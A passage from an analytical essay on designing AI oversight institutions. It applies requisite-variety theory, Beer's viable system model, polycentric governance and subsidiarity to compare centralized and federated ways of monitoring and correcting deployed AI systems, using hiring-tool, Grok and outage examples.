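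Monitoring also depends on how much a model's reasoning and actions reveal. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's document on the model's safety, in which the company acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors. For large-scale use outside the company, OpenAI treats monitoring as an additional layer of protection and relies mainly on the model's own alignment, its disposition to act as its makers intend, for which the system card says there is "no substitute". In Ashby's model, the greater difficulty of monitoring Astra is a loss of capacity in the channel that carries information to the controller. An oversight body could not make up for this loss by running more monitors on the same transcripts.

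## Local problems, shared problems and the level at which to decide

Filters, trained staff and AI monitors all add to an oversight body's total capacity, but the usefulness of that capacity also depends on how many deployments one decision can reach. Nurses in a thousand hospitals can together correct far more triage errors in a day than a national authority can, but no nurse can withdraw a faulty update from every hospital. An authority that can order the withdrawal may not know which hospital has a broken data feed.

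Ashby's law compares only totals, so it does not distinguish between these two shortages. *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2022) extends it to a multi-scale law of requisite variety, under which a system can be effective only if it has at least as much complexity as its environment at every scale. Complexity here means variety in bits, and the environment includes only conditions that require different responses. Scale is the number of components that act together in a behaviour, a definition also found in *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam, 2014). Repairing one hospital's data feed is a response at scale 1, and withdrawing an update from 200 hospitals is a response at scale 200.

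### Complexity profiles and the sum rule

The simplest example has two rooms with a thermostat in each. A thermostat is on or off, and a room needs heat or does not. Let x₁ and x₂ be the thermostats' settings and y₁ and y₂ the rooms' needs. The thermostats match the rooms if each setting leaves no uncertainty about the need of its own room:

H(y₁|x₁) = H(y₂|x₂) = 0

A complexity profile, written C(n), gives a system's complexity at each scale n. With two components, C(1) is the entropy of the pair and C(2) is the information that the two have in common. If both states are equally likely, the profiles in bits are:

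| System | C(1) | C(2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms that need heat independently | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rooms that always need heat together | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Thermostats that switch independently | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Thermostats that share one switch | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove that a system X can match its environment Y only if:

C_X(n) ≥ C_Y(n) for every n

Two thermostats that share a switch cannot serve two rooms with independent needs, because the thermostats have 1 bit of variety at scale 1 and the rooms have 2. If the rooms always need heat together, thermostats that switch independently of each other cannot serve them, because those thermostats have no variety at scale 2. Ashby's law would not predict this second failure, since the thermostats' 2 bits of variety exceed the rooms' 1 bit.

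The last column of the table illustrates the sum rule. If a system's components are x₁, x₂ and so on, then:

C(1) + C(2) + C(3) + … = H(x₁) + H(x₂) + H(x₃) + …

The right-hand side depends only on what each component can do by itself. Connecting the components therefore moves complexity from one scale to another without changing the total. The two thermostats gain one bit at scale 2 when they share a switch, and they lose one at scale 1 because they can no longer differ.

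*An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2019) gives the example of a factory. If all the workers join one assembly line, they can make many identical cars. If they work separately, they can make many kinds of product but only a few of each. This trade-off applies to a fixed set of workers with fixed abilities, so a factory that buys new machinery may increase both quantity and variety. An oversight body could do the same by adding AI monitors.

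### A hierarchy of seven people

A larger example has a leader with two subordinates, who each have two subordinates of their own. Three variables, each with complexity c, describe what each person does, so one person's complexity is 3c. If everyone follows the leader completely, an observer who knows what one person is doing knows what all seven are doing. The complexity is then 3c at every scale from 1 to 7, which adds up to 21c. If all seven act independently, all 21c is at scale 1 and the complexity at larger scales is zero.

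Most organizations are somewhere in between. Suppose the leader sets one variable for everybody and lets each person choose the other two. The shared variable contributes c at every scale from 1 to 7, and the fourteen free ones contribute 14c at scale 1. The profile is 15c at scale 1 and c at each scale from 2 to 7, which again adds up to 21c. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam don't consider any type of hierarchy better in itself, because the best profile depends on the tasks.

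The 1,000 AI deployments of the base case also have a profile. Suppose that each of five models serves 200 deployments, and that 2 of each deployment's 3 bits depend on its model and 1 on its local setting. The profile is then 1,010 bits at scale 1 and 10 bits at every scale from 2 to 200, for a total of 3,000 across all scales. The 1,010 bits match the earlier calculation, but the profile also shows that 10 of them require responses that agree across 200 deployments. An overseer who can only settle cases one at a time may be unable to provide such responses.

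### Uniform rules and local conditions

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam apply the law to education policy. If towns have different needs and the national government sets the whole policy, the policy cannot vary independently from town to town as the needs do, so it will not match them. A central AI authority would have this problem if it gave every deployment the same response. For example, if it ordered banks to retrain their models after every sudden rise in rejected loan applications, this would help the rural bank whose young applicants had moved to seasonal contracts, but not the city bank with the broken form.

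*Special Operations Forces* (Norman and Bar-Yam, 2016) explains why hierarchies tend towards such responses. Each level filters out detail before it reports upwards, and the lost details are "precisely the ones relevant to small scale decisions". Orders from above miss the same details. Norman and Bar-Yam compare small special forces units to immune cells, which respond to whatever is next to them, and conventional armies to muscles, whose fibres pull together. Neither kind of force can do the other's job. The analogy also leaves a role for the centre, because immune cells act locally but the body trains them in the bone marrow and lymph nodes.

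The law constrains behaviour, so it does not count against every central body. A national authority with a separate team for each hospital, each free to issue different orders, could have the same profile as a thousand separate authorities. It would have difficulty with decisions that involve everybody because, as Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam point out, these can be no more complex in a hierarchy than the people at the top can handle. Having enough responses is also much easier than assigning them correctly, since ten conditions and ten responses can be paired off in 3,628,800 ways.

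### Twenty bodies and one shared fault

The opposite failure occurs when separate bodies face a problem that needs a joint response. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam give the examples of international trade and the regulation of a company that operates in many cities. Cities could not manage either one by each setting its own policy. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a proposal for AI governance, argues more broadly that distributed systems handle systemic shocks poorly and that stability comes primarily from central functions, such as an AI oversight body with the power to demand evidence.

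The theorem does not support such a general conclusion. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam note that it does not address causes. If two rooms get cold at the same time, two unconnected thermostats will switch on together, because each reads its own room. Twenty oversight bodies could likewise respond in unison to a fault in a shared model without taking orders from anyone, provided each noticed the fault and acted.

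That is a demanding condition. Suppose 20 bodies each oversee one sector, and each has a 90% chance of acting in time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do so is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

In the other 88% of cases, at least one sector stays exposed. Each body would need to be about 99.5% reliable to give a 90% chance that all 20 act. A shared alert that raised each body's reliability to 99% would bring that chance to 82%, so communication between the bodies could provide most of the improvement needed.

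A single central body with the same 90% reliability protects every sector nine times out of ten and no sector the tenth time. Both arrangements protect 90% of the sectors on average, but the 20 bodies nearly always protect most of them. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe a similar effect from tying 100 unsteady ladders together. Each ladder becomes less likely to fall, but now they may all fall at once.

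The better arrangement depends on how much a partial response helps. If the fault makes chatbots invent refund deadlines, correcting it in 18 of 20 sectors prevents about 90% of the harm. If it lets an attacker use one company's agents to take over another's, a single unprotected sector may be enough to restart the problem. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of a vulnerability in a widely used automated stock-trading tool, where regulators may have to intervene before much harm is visible and in a way that works across a very large number of firms. The paper suggests that human checks may be ineffective at this scale and that automated oversight may become necessary despite its faults.

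The calculation also changes if any of the 20 bodies can make the provider withdraw the model everywhere. Only one of them then has to act, and at least one almost certainly will. But a mistaken order would also apply everywhere. If each body had a 1% chance of ordering an unnecessary withdrawal, there would be an 18% chance that at least one did so.

Medicines provide some evidence of how separate authorities respond to the same problem. *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* covers new medicines that the European Medicines Agency authorized between 2001 and 2010. By April 2013, regulators in France, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom had issued 95 distinct safety warnings and withdrawals. Only 20 of these, or 21%, came from all four. Each regulator had issued about two-thirds of the 95 on average, so if the four had acted independently,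 about 19% would have come from all of them. They agreed more often on withdrawals, the strongest measure, as three of the five happened in all four countries.

*Comparative Analysis of Medicines Safety Advisories* (Perry, Bhasale and colleagues, 2019) compared advisories from regulators in Australia, Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom. According to the University of British Columbia, the four regulators made consistent decisions about whether to warn the public only 10% of the time between 2007 and 2016.

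A missing warning is not always a failure. RAPS (2019), a society for people who work in regulation, reported on a published response to the four-country study. According to that response, regulators mainly announce new risks by changing a medicine's label, and each has its own criteria for issuing anything further. They exchange information to understand one another's decisions, and reaching the same outcome is not their primary aim. The studies are therefore good evidence that separate authorities often respond differently to a shared problem, but they do not establish how often the difference harmed patients. They also suggest that sharing information is not enough if a problem needs every authority to act.

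### AI harms at different scales

The loss of PocketOS's database was a local problem, because the company could have changed the agent's permissions and its own backups without outside help.

The pymetrics hiring models are harder to classify as a local or shared problem. Their adverse impact was visible only in individual positions, but one stricter retraining rule might have fixed every affected model. The same harm may therefore be best monitored at one level and corrected at another.

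Some faults reach all of a provider's customers. At the start of December 2026, ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex had more errors than usual for a second consecutive day. International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?* (2026) reports failed messages, unavailable conversations and trouble starting coding threads. Only OpenAI could repair its service. A customer could keep a second supplier or a manual procedure ready, but this would limit the damage only for that customer.

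The Grok scandal was a problem shared across borders. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social media platform X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, including children. Grok generated at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). In January 2026, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines each temporarily blocked Grok. A national block can keep a country's residents from using Grok, but it cannot stop people abroad from altering residents' photographs. Changing Grok's safeguards would protect people in every country.

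The European Commission can act for the whole European Union, but it had not decided its case against X by 3 December 2026, most of a year after the scandal. Vergnolle also found that none of X's three annual reports on the risks of its platform had mentioned Grok. An authority with a wide remit can thus be slow both to get information and to act. The provider was in the best position to act, but internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

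A decision at the largest scale can be quick and still fit the problem badly. In June 2026, the US government directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, including those the directive did not cover. Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam warn that wrong decisions at high levels affect more of a system and tend to take longer to reverse.

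The scale of a problem may be unclear while it is happening. In November 2026, failures in the United States grounded flights, stopped cash machines and cut people off from their email. AFP's *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (2026) attributes them to a mix of ageing systems and AI-driven repairs. The owner of an ageing system needs to replace it, but if many organizations are rushing out similar repairs, they might do better to agree on the order and pace. Someone watching only one of these organizations could not have told the two cases apart.

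### Dividing oversight along the right lines

Even a group with enough capacity at every scale can fail if its members are badly divided among tasks. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam imagine two pairs of friends who have to move two couches. Each person can lift 100 pounds, each couch weighs 200 pounds, and people can coordinate only with their own friend. They can move both couches if each pair takes one, but neither if the friends in each pair go to different couches, because the two people at each couch then cannot coordinate their lifting.

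This follows from the multi-scale law, which applies to every subset of a system as well as to the whole. The people at each couch need enough complexity at the right scale for that couch, and spare coordination elsewhere does not help them.

AI oversight can go wrong in the same way. Suppose one hospital and one bank use model A, while another hospital and another bank use model B. A health authority oversees the hospitals, a financial authority oversees the banks, and the two never communicate. This works for problems confined to one sector, such as a new disease that changes which symptoms are urgent. But if model A develops a fault, the hospital and the bank that use it need a joint response, and they have different overseers. Two authorities organized by model would handle this fault easily, but the hospitals facing the new disease would then have different overseers.

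Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam suggest that American government has a similar problem. Large cities in different states may have more in common with one another than with the countryside around them, so a state can be the wrong unit for some policies. Their rule of thumb is that people should decide together about parts of a system that depend on each other, and be able to decide separately about parts that don't. In health care, for instance, they consider large top-down organizations suitable for delivering vaccines, because nearly everyone needs the same thing, but they think managing individual patients requires local variety.

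Applied to AI, the rule would let the company that owns a database set its permissions, while one decision about a faulty model would cover all its users. The rule does not favour central or federated oversight in general. A hospital's triage tool belongs both to a sector and to a group of deployments that use the same model, so no single division of responsibilities can follow the rule for every problem, and some decisions will have to cross boundaries.

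Authorities can make joint decisions through direct links with one another as well as through a central superior. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam give the example of cities that copy one another's successful policies, so that a good policy can spread widely without a national decision. This takes time, so it would suit gradual improvements in triage better than a fault that needs a response the same day. If the links are too strong, authorities may all copy the first one to act and lose the variety that justified having several.

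Making different decisions at different levels also creates problems. The eurozone has one monetary policy, but its member countries mostly set their own taxes and spending. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam report that many economists blame this mismatch for some of the eurozone's troubles. In oversight, if a central body set the limit on missed urgent cases and a local body controlled emergency department staffing, they could similarly hinder each other.

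### Estimating a profile

This reasoning about towns, currencies and oversight bodies rests on estimates. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam say that nobody has precisely calculated the profiles in their social examples or even defined the scales. They argue that a rough comparison is enough when the mismatch is large. That is reasonable for a national authority that sends identical orders to a thousand very different hospitals, but a rough comparison offers little help in choosing between, say, five oversight bodies and eight.

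*From Big Data To Important Information* (2016) describes a practical shortcut in which one identifies sets of components that behave alike and then, for each size, counts the sets at least that large. An AI authority could try this with its incident records. If a year's records contained 100 faults that each affected one deployment, ten that each affected 20 and one that affected 300, the count would be 111 at scale 1, 11 at scale 20 and 1 at scale 300. These counts would give a first idea of how many problems called for a joint response, though they would depend on whether investigators had recognised which incidents had a common cause.

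The profile also depends on how the analyst divides the system. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam calculate it by cutting a system into one part, then two, then three, and adding up the entropies of the parts each time. C(n) is the amount by which the total rises when the number of parts reaches n. For example, four components of 1 bit each, of which the first two always agree and the others are independent, have 3 bits of entropy as a whole. If the first cut separates the two that agree, the total rises to 4, and the profile is 3, 1, 0, 0. If the first cut keeps them together and the second separates them, the profile is 3, 0, 1, 0. The shared bit therefore appears at scale 2 or scale 3 depending on the cuts, although two components share it in both cases. The profile of the 1,000 deployments also depends on the cuts, which are assumed to spread each model's users evenly across the parts.

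The multi-scale law holds for any such sequence of cuts, as long as the analyst divides the system and its environment in the same way. A mismatch under any one sequence is therefore enough to rule out a structure. In *A Formal Definition of Scale-Dependent Complexity*, the published version of their paper, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2025) consider this an advantage, though they add that some divisions describe a system much better than others.

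A profile cannot prove that a structure is adequate. Two thermostats that heat warm rooms and leave cold ones unheated have the same profile as two that work properly, because each setting still shows exactly what its room needs. An oversight system could likewise have enough variety at every scale and still suspend the wrong models.

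## Forms of federated oversight and what each costs

When the members of an oversight system disagree about which AI models to suspend, whose view prevails depends on how the system divides authority.

Suppose a company sells an AI hiring tool to 500 employers, 50 in each of ten countries. The tool scores applications and recommends whom to interview. An update makes it mark down every applicant with an employment gap, in all ten countries. In Austria it also undervalues a vocational certificate that hardly anyone holds elsewhere. The provider could fix the employment-gap fault everywhere with one repair, but only someone who knows the certificate is likely to notice the Austrian fault.

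The table shows who would hold the four functions of oversight, and who would settle disputes, under five arrangements.

| Form | Sets standards | Watches | Decides | Intervenes | Settles disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | One body for all ten countries | The same body | The same body | The same body | The body itself, subject to the courts |
| Delegated | The central body | National offices on its behalf | National offices, unless the centre takes over | National offices or the centre | The central body |
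| Federated | All ten countries jointly, with national additions | National authorities | Each authority for its own country, the centre on listed matters | Whoever decided | A joint board or court named in the common rules |
| Polycentric | Each authority within its remit | Each authority | Each authority | Each authority | Negotiation, or a court with jurisdiction |
| Private assessors | A public authority | Assessors it has approved | Assessors certify, but the authority can overrule them | The authority | The authority, then the courts |

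A single body with records from all 500 employers could find the employment-gap fault quickly and order one repair. It might never notice the certificate fault, which affects a tiny share of all applicants. An Austrian office, whether delegated or independent, would be more likely to notice it.

Those two differ when Austria wants to suspend the tool and the centre thinks a repair is enough. Under delegation, the centre takes the case back and the tool stays in use. In a federation, Austria's suspension stands in Austria unless the common rules reserve such cases for the centre or the joint board overturns it. Under a polycentric arrangement, Austria's labour inspectorate, equality body and data protection authority could each issue an order, and the provider would have to satisfy all three or go to court.

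Independence is less useful for the employment-gap fault. A federation can fix the fault with one order only if its common rules let the centre command the provider. Otherwise ten authorities have to act, and they may want different fixes. One might tell the provider to ignore all gaps, and another might tell it to ignore only those due to parental leave.

### The viable system model

Stafford Beer worked out in detail how a centre and its units could share control. In *The Viable System Model* (1989), he calls a system viable if it is "capable of independent existence", and holds that every such system, whether an animal, a company or a state, needs five subsystems. He traces the idea to 1947–48, when he ran an experimental army unit of 180 illiterate soldiers and began to suspect that the same patterns governed each man and the unit.

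Schwaninger and Scheef describe the five functions in *A Test of the Viable System Model* (2016). The invented examples here apply them to a network of authorities that oversees the hiring tool.

| System | Function | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | Does the work, in units that manage themselves | The ten national authorities |
| Two | Coordinates the units and damps conflicts between them | A shared format for incident reports |
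| Three | Runs the whole from day to day and allots resources | A central office that assigns budgets |
| Four | Looks outward and ahead | A team that tests hiring models due next year |
| Five | Sets the identity and ground rules, and balances Three against Four | A governing board |

Under Beer's recursion theorem, "any viable system contains, and is contained in, a viable system", so each national authority would have its own five functions, as would each of its regional offices. Espejo and Gill, in *The Viable System Model as a Framework for Understanding Organizations*, compare this to a Russian doll with twins or triplets inside it at every level. Each level absorbs most of the variety it meets, so the level above deals only with the rest.

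Under this model, the Austrian authority would set detailed standards, monitor, decide and intervene in Austria, within the ground rules System Five sets. System Three would negotiate targets and resources with the authority, and System Five would settle conflicts between present needs and future plans.

Espinosa (2023) explains that the units get as much autonomy as possible so that they can respond quickly, and Schwaninger and Scheef add that the centre intervenes only if the cohesion of the whole organization is in danger. But Beer warns that autonomy "does not mean zero interference". He calls a buyer's promise to respect an acquired company's independence "poppycock", because belonging to a larger whole always takes up some of a unit's variety. A buyer that left its new subsidiary completely free might even become the target of a reverse takeover.

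The model leaves open who decides when cohesion is in danger, so it fits both delegated and federated oversight. If the centre decides, Austria may suspend the hiring tool only as long as the centre agrees that the matter is local. That arrangement is delegated, however much freedom Austria has in practice. If a court or joint board decides, the arrangement is federated.

### Auditing without commanding

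A centre that relies on its units' reports sees what their managers choose to tell it. Beer's model therefore includes an audit channel, System Three*, through which the centre looks directly at a unit's operations without going through its managers. Espejo and Gill say these audits should be sporadic, so that nobody can prepare for them, and infrequent, so that they do not undermine the unit's managers. They also say the centre should declare the audits openly and look only one level down, because inspecting lower levels from the top is unworkable and signals a breakdown of trust.

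In the hiring case, central auditors could read a sample of the inspectors' case files in Vienna. They could not inspect an Austrian employer's personnel department, which is the national authority's responsibility. The audit would show whether the inspectors had ignored complaints about the certificate.

AI monitors that read every log would break at least two of the rules, because they run constantly and can look at any level. They weaken one reason for the rules, which is that the centre cannot handle so much detail, but they would still affect trust. An Austrian inspector who knows that the centre has already read the same logs may wait for instructions, and the network then loses the local judgment it kept a separate authority for.

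Without System Two to coordinate them, units fight over resources. Beer also describes a failure that occurs when System Four is weak and the people in System Five have come up through System Three. As soon as something goes wrong in operations, they "dive down" into the sort of problem they know, and nobody is left to plan. For example, a board member who used to run inspections might take over the Austrian case while new hiring models went untested.

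### Tests and criticisms of the model

The model has long been used but little tested. Beer lists work for steelmakers, banks, railways, health services and governments, including Chile's Project Cybersyn, but acknowledges that nobody had kept a systematic archive. Walker (2022) reports Beer's own figure of efficiency gains between 30% and 60%. Walker wanted to ask a small business what the model had done for it but could not, because most of the applications were in very large companies outside the United Kingdom. Schwaninger and Scheef know of no published account of an application that failed. Consultants and enthusiasts wrote many of the accounts, so the absence of reported failures probably reflects what people choose to publish more than how well the model works.

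Schwaninger and Scheef tried to do better with a survey at an Austrian business congress, which produced 261 usable questionnaires, mostly from senior managers. Respondents rated how well developed each of the five functions was in their organization. They also rated its culture on scales between opposites such as open and closed or modest and arrogant, and these ratings served as a stand-in for viability. Higher ratings for Systems One, Two, Four and Five were associated with a healthier culture. For System Three, the central management of operations, the association was slightly negative overall and more clearly negative in organizations with fewer than 50 people.

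The researchers suspect that their questions missed new ways in which companies manage operations centrally, such as through teams. Alternatively, central operational management may add little. The survey cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, because the same people rated structure and culture at the same time, and firms that had already failed could not respond. It also provides no separate evidence on the audit channel, because the researchers could not distinguish it statistically from the rest of System Three.

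The survey also casts doubt on the claim that all five functions are necessary, because 212 organizations had none of them at a strong level by its standard, yet all still existed. Beer had already argued that an organization's existence today does not guarantee that it will last. This is reasonable, but it makes the claim hard to refute without following organizations for years. Beer also considers the boundaries of a viable system arbitrary, which gives an analyst more room to make a case fit the model. Amey, one of the critics Schwaninger and Scheef cite, finds the model too general.

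Other critics object on political grounds. Werner Ulrich argued in 1983 that the model's logic incapacitates and dominates people. Michael Jackson called it "unitary" and "functionalist", meaning roughly that it assumes a common purpose and neglects conflict. Espinosa (2025), in *Revisiting the Viable System Model as an emancipatory systems approach*, disputes this reading and notes that Jackson has become more supportive. Jackson's objection has some force for oversight, because the ten countries may disagree about what fair hiring means, and System Five can state a common purpose only after they have agreed on one. Managers have been slow to adopt the model. *Theoretical notes regarding the practical application of Stafford Beer’s viable system model* (2017) finds that adoption has stalled between the early adopters and the early majority.

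### Polycentric governance

Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren introduced the idea of polycentric government in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas with many formally independent decision-making centres. Reformers saw these areas as chaotic, but the three argued that only observation could show whether the centres formed a working system. Even without a single superior, the centres might take account of one another, make contracts, cooperate, or turn to a central mechanism such as a court to resolve conflicts.

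Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested this on police departments. In the 1970s reformers wanted to merge small departments into large ones, expecting economies of scale. The researchers compared departments of different sizes that served similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis, and others repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. On multiple indicators, they found no case in which a large centralized department did better than the smaller ones.

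A wider study of 80 metropolitan areas found that departments rarely duplicated one another's services to the same residents. It also found that areas were more efficient when many departments served the public directly and only a few producers ran radio communications and crime laboratories. Patrol officers benefit from knowing a neighbourhood, whereas a laboratory can analyse samples from anywhere. The equivalent for the hiring tool would be ten national authorities that share one testing laboratory.

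Part of the Ostroms' explanation does not apply to AI. Residents who dislike their local services can move to another town, and small communities that buy services from a larger producer can switch to another, which puts pressure on poor performers. A rejected applicant cannot choose which authority oversees the hiring tool, but the company that sells the tool may be able to, and that company may want weaker oversight.

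In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*, Elinor Ostrom (2009) expects small and medium-sized units to do well if information networks link them and monitoring takes place at all levels. Without such links, ten authorities could still try different rules, but none would learn from the others.

*Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) finds that community policing in the United States, which the Ostrom studies had supported, was generally ineffective once it spread widely. It attributes this to strategic interplay between federal, state and local forces. This does not overturn the comparison of large and small departments, since community policing is a way of working and not a size. But it suggests that local bodies can fail because of how they deal with the levels above them, even when their size suits the task.

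### Subsidiarity

Subsidiarity is a rule for deciding who should do the work, unlike the Ostroms' research, which studied who did it well. Under the European Union's treaties, the Union may act in areas where it shares authority with its members only if they cannot achieve the aim sufficiently by themselves and the Union can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects. The Union, as the higher level, therefore has to show that both conditions are met.

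This test can be applied to each function of oversight separately. The certificate fault fails on all of them because Austria can watch, decide and intervene alone. National authorities can watch for the employment-gap fault, but an order to the provider passes because it affects all ten countries. A common standard for how the tool treats career gaps probably passes too, though a country with unusually long parental leave might object.

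National parliaments can challenge a European proposal on subsidiarity grounds, and if enough of them do, the European Commission has to review it. The Court of Justice settles disputes over laws already in force. Subsidiarity therefore needs an arbiter with authority over both levels. Someone must also judge what national authorities can "sufficiently" achieve, which is hard to do before anyone knows how faults in a new kind of AI behave. In terms of the multi-scale law, subsidiarity puts each decision at the smallest scale that covers the problem.

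### Private assessors under public supervision

A public authority can also leave monitoring to private firms, as New York City does for hiring tools under its Local Law 144. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city sets the standard, the auditor tests the tool for bias, the employer decides whether to keep using it, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties.

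The arrangement adds capacity without adding public staff, and an auditor who works for many employers gains experience with many tools. But auditors check only what the standard covers. New York's audits compare selection rates by sex, race and ethnicity, so they would detect the employment-gap fault only indirectly, if women had more gaps than men. An annual audit could also come eleven months after the update that caused the fault.

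The main weakness in New York was supervision. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged its enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's team found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Assessors cannot help with employers who never hire them, and the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit, according to the Comptroller's notice, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

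These were only possible breaches, and a sample of 32 is small, but the episode still supports overlapping remits because a second public body with its own inspection powers found what the first had missed.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets", in which governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators, and each AI company would have to buy regulation from one of them. Competition would give the private regulators a reason to find better methods, but also a reason to please the companies that hire them, so the government would have to check results and withdraw licences. Delegation reduces the variety that the public authority has to handle, but the authority must still be able to recognise a bad assessor. American aviation regulators failed to do this in time with Boeing's own certification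 staff.

### One AI agency or several

The lawyer Andrew Tutt made an early case for a single agency in 2017, proposing an "FDA for algorithms" that would approve certain systems before anyone could sell them. A specialised agency can gather scarce experts, give companies a single regulator to deal with and answer to the public for failures. If it missed the employment-gap fault, it would clearly be responsible.

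New York State is an example of federated oversight without a strong centre. *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State* (Werner, 2025) reports that state auditors found agencies largely on their own in regulating their use of AI, and warned that this risked misuse. The auditors did not compare these agencies with those in a centralized state, so their finding does not show how much a stronger centre would reduce the risk.

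In 2020 Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of other international regimes to weigh the same choice between centralized and fragmented governance at the international level. They argued that a central institution would be more efficient and have more political power, but that it could be slow and brittle, and countries might be reluctant to join if its rules were strict. They concluded that the details of the institution's design matter more than centralization itself, and that locking in a bad central body could be worse than staying fragmented.

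More recent proposals mostly mix the forms. *The Digital Gorilla* and Telukunta and colleagues, for example, both combine local oversight with strong central functions. For the hiring tool, either design would probably deal with both faults, as long as the Austrians could act on the certificate without waiting for the centre.

### How dividing oversight creates costs

Oversight has a gap when each overseer has reason to think a problem is another's responsibility. The Austrian labour inspectorate may treat the hiring tool as a data protection matter, while the data protection authority may treat a misjudged certificate as a labour matter. Gaube and colleagues found the same risk in theory with only two overseers. Overlapping remits close such gaps, but only if each body can act without first proving that the case is its own.

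Overlapping authorities can place duplicate demands on a provider. If all ten require their own audit in their own format, the provider pays for ten audits of one model. A large company can afford this more easily than a small competitor, so the cost may also reduce the variety of tools on the market. The usual remedy is mutual recognition, in which each country accepts the others' approvals.

Mutual recognition lets the provider choose the weakest supervisor. Suppose the ten authorities' chances of catching a serious fault range from 50% to 95% in steps of five points, with an average of 72.5%. If the provider may choose, it can go to the weakest, and all ten countries then have a 50% chance of catching the fault. If instead every authority tests the tool and a finding by any one of them counts everywhere, the chance is at least 95%, even if they all tend to make the same mistakes. The ten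 authorities can thus perform much worse or much better than one average body, depending on whether they share approvals or objections. Sharing objections requires more tests and produces more false alarms.

Elinor Ostrom (2010) considered similar problems in climate policy. She asked whether action by many governments leads to leakage, inconsistent policies, inadequate certification, gaming and free riding. In AI oversight, leakage would mean a provider moving to a country with weaker rules. Free riding would mean a country letting its neighbours pay for tests and using their results, which does little harm until most countries do it.

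Dividing oversight among national authorities also spreads expertise thin. Suppose overseeing the tool requires knowledge of statistics, machine learning, employment law, security and psychological testing, and the ten countries have 20 specialists between them, each of whom knows one field. A single authority could have four specialists in each field. Ten authorities would have two specialists each, so every authority would have nobody in at least three of the five fields. A shared laboratory would solve most of this, as it did for the police, but the authorities would then all depend on the laboratory's judgment.

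The last drawback is that information stays in the unit where it arose. Espejo and Gill describe how knowledge gets trapped in local networks when an organization divides into loosely connected units. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to a City & State (2026) article on a state audit. The city points out that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools, but nobody can tell from the list's length how many are missing.

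Trapped information can also make authorities disagree when nothing real divides them. Suppose the tool recommends 50% of men and 40% of women for interviews in every country, and each authority has records on 100 men and 100 women. The standard error of the difference is:

√[(0.5 × 0.5)/100 + (0.4 × 0.6)/100] = 0.07

The difference of 0.10 is then about 1.4 standard errors, short of the 1.96 that statisticians usually require. Chance variation would push the result over that threshold in about three of the ten countries, so about three authorities would find discrimination and seven would not, although the tool behaves identically everywhere. With the records pooled, the standard error falls to 0.022 and the difference is about 4.5 standard errors, which leaves very little doubt. The problem comes from dividing the monitoring, since the authorities could pool their records and still decide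 separately.

### Layers and lost signals

Federations often add layers, such as regional offices and joint boards, between the people who see problems and those who set the rules. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (McCaul, 2026) models the effect of these layers mathematically. In the model, a population judges the results of a rule at regular intervals, and the rule changes according to the majority's verdict. For example, 500 employers might vote each month on whether the limits on the hiring tool are too strict, and the central body would loosen or tighten them accordingly.

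Large majorities are decisive even when each member has only a slight preference, so the reaction to a small error grows with the size of the population. With N members, the strength of this reaction, called the gain, is approximately:

K ≈ αβ√(2N/π)

Here α is the size of each revision and β is how sensitive each member is to the error. If K exceeds a critical value, every revision overshoots, and the limits alternate between too strict and too loose.

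Layers calm the system because each link between them passes on only part of the signal. If a link transmits a fraction a, then L layers reduce the gain to:

K × a^(L − 1)

With a = 0.8, quadrupling the population doubles the gain, and about three more layers are needed to bring it back down. The required number of layers grows with the logarithm of the population. But a warning from below passes through the same links, so it arrives later and, after three of them, has only about half its strength. In one of McCaul's examples, with 301 members and a deadline of four voting periods, only three or four layers work. With two, the system is unstable, and with five, no signal can reach the top in time.

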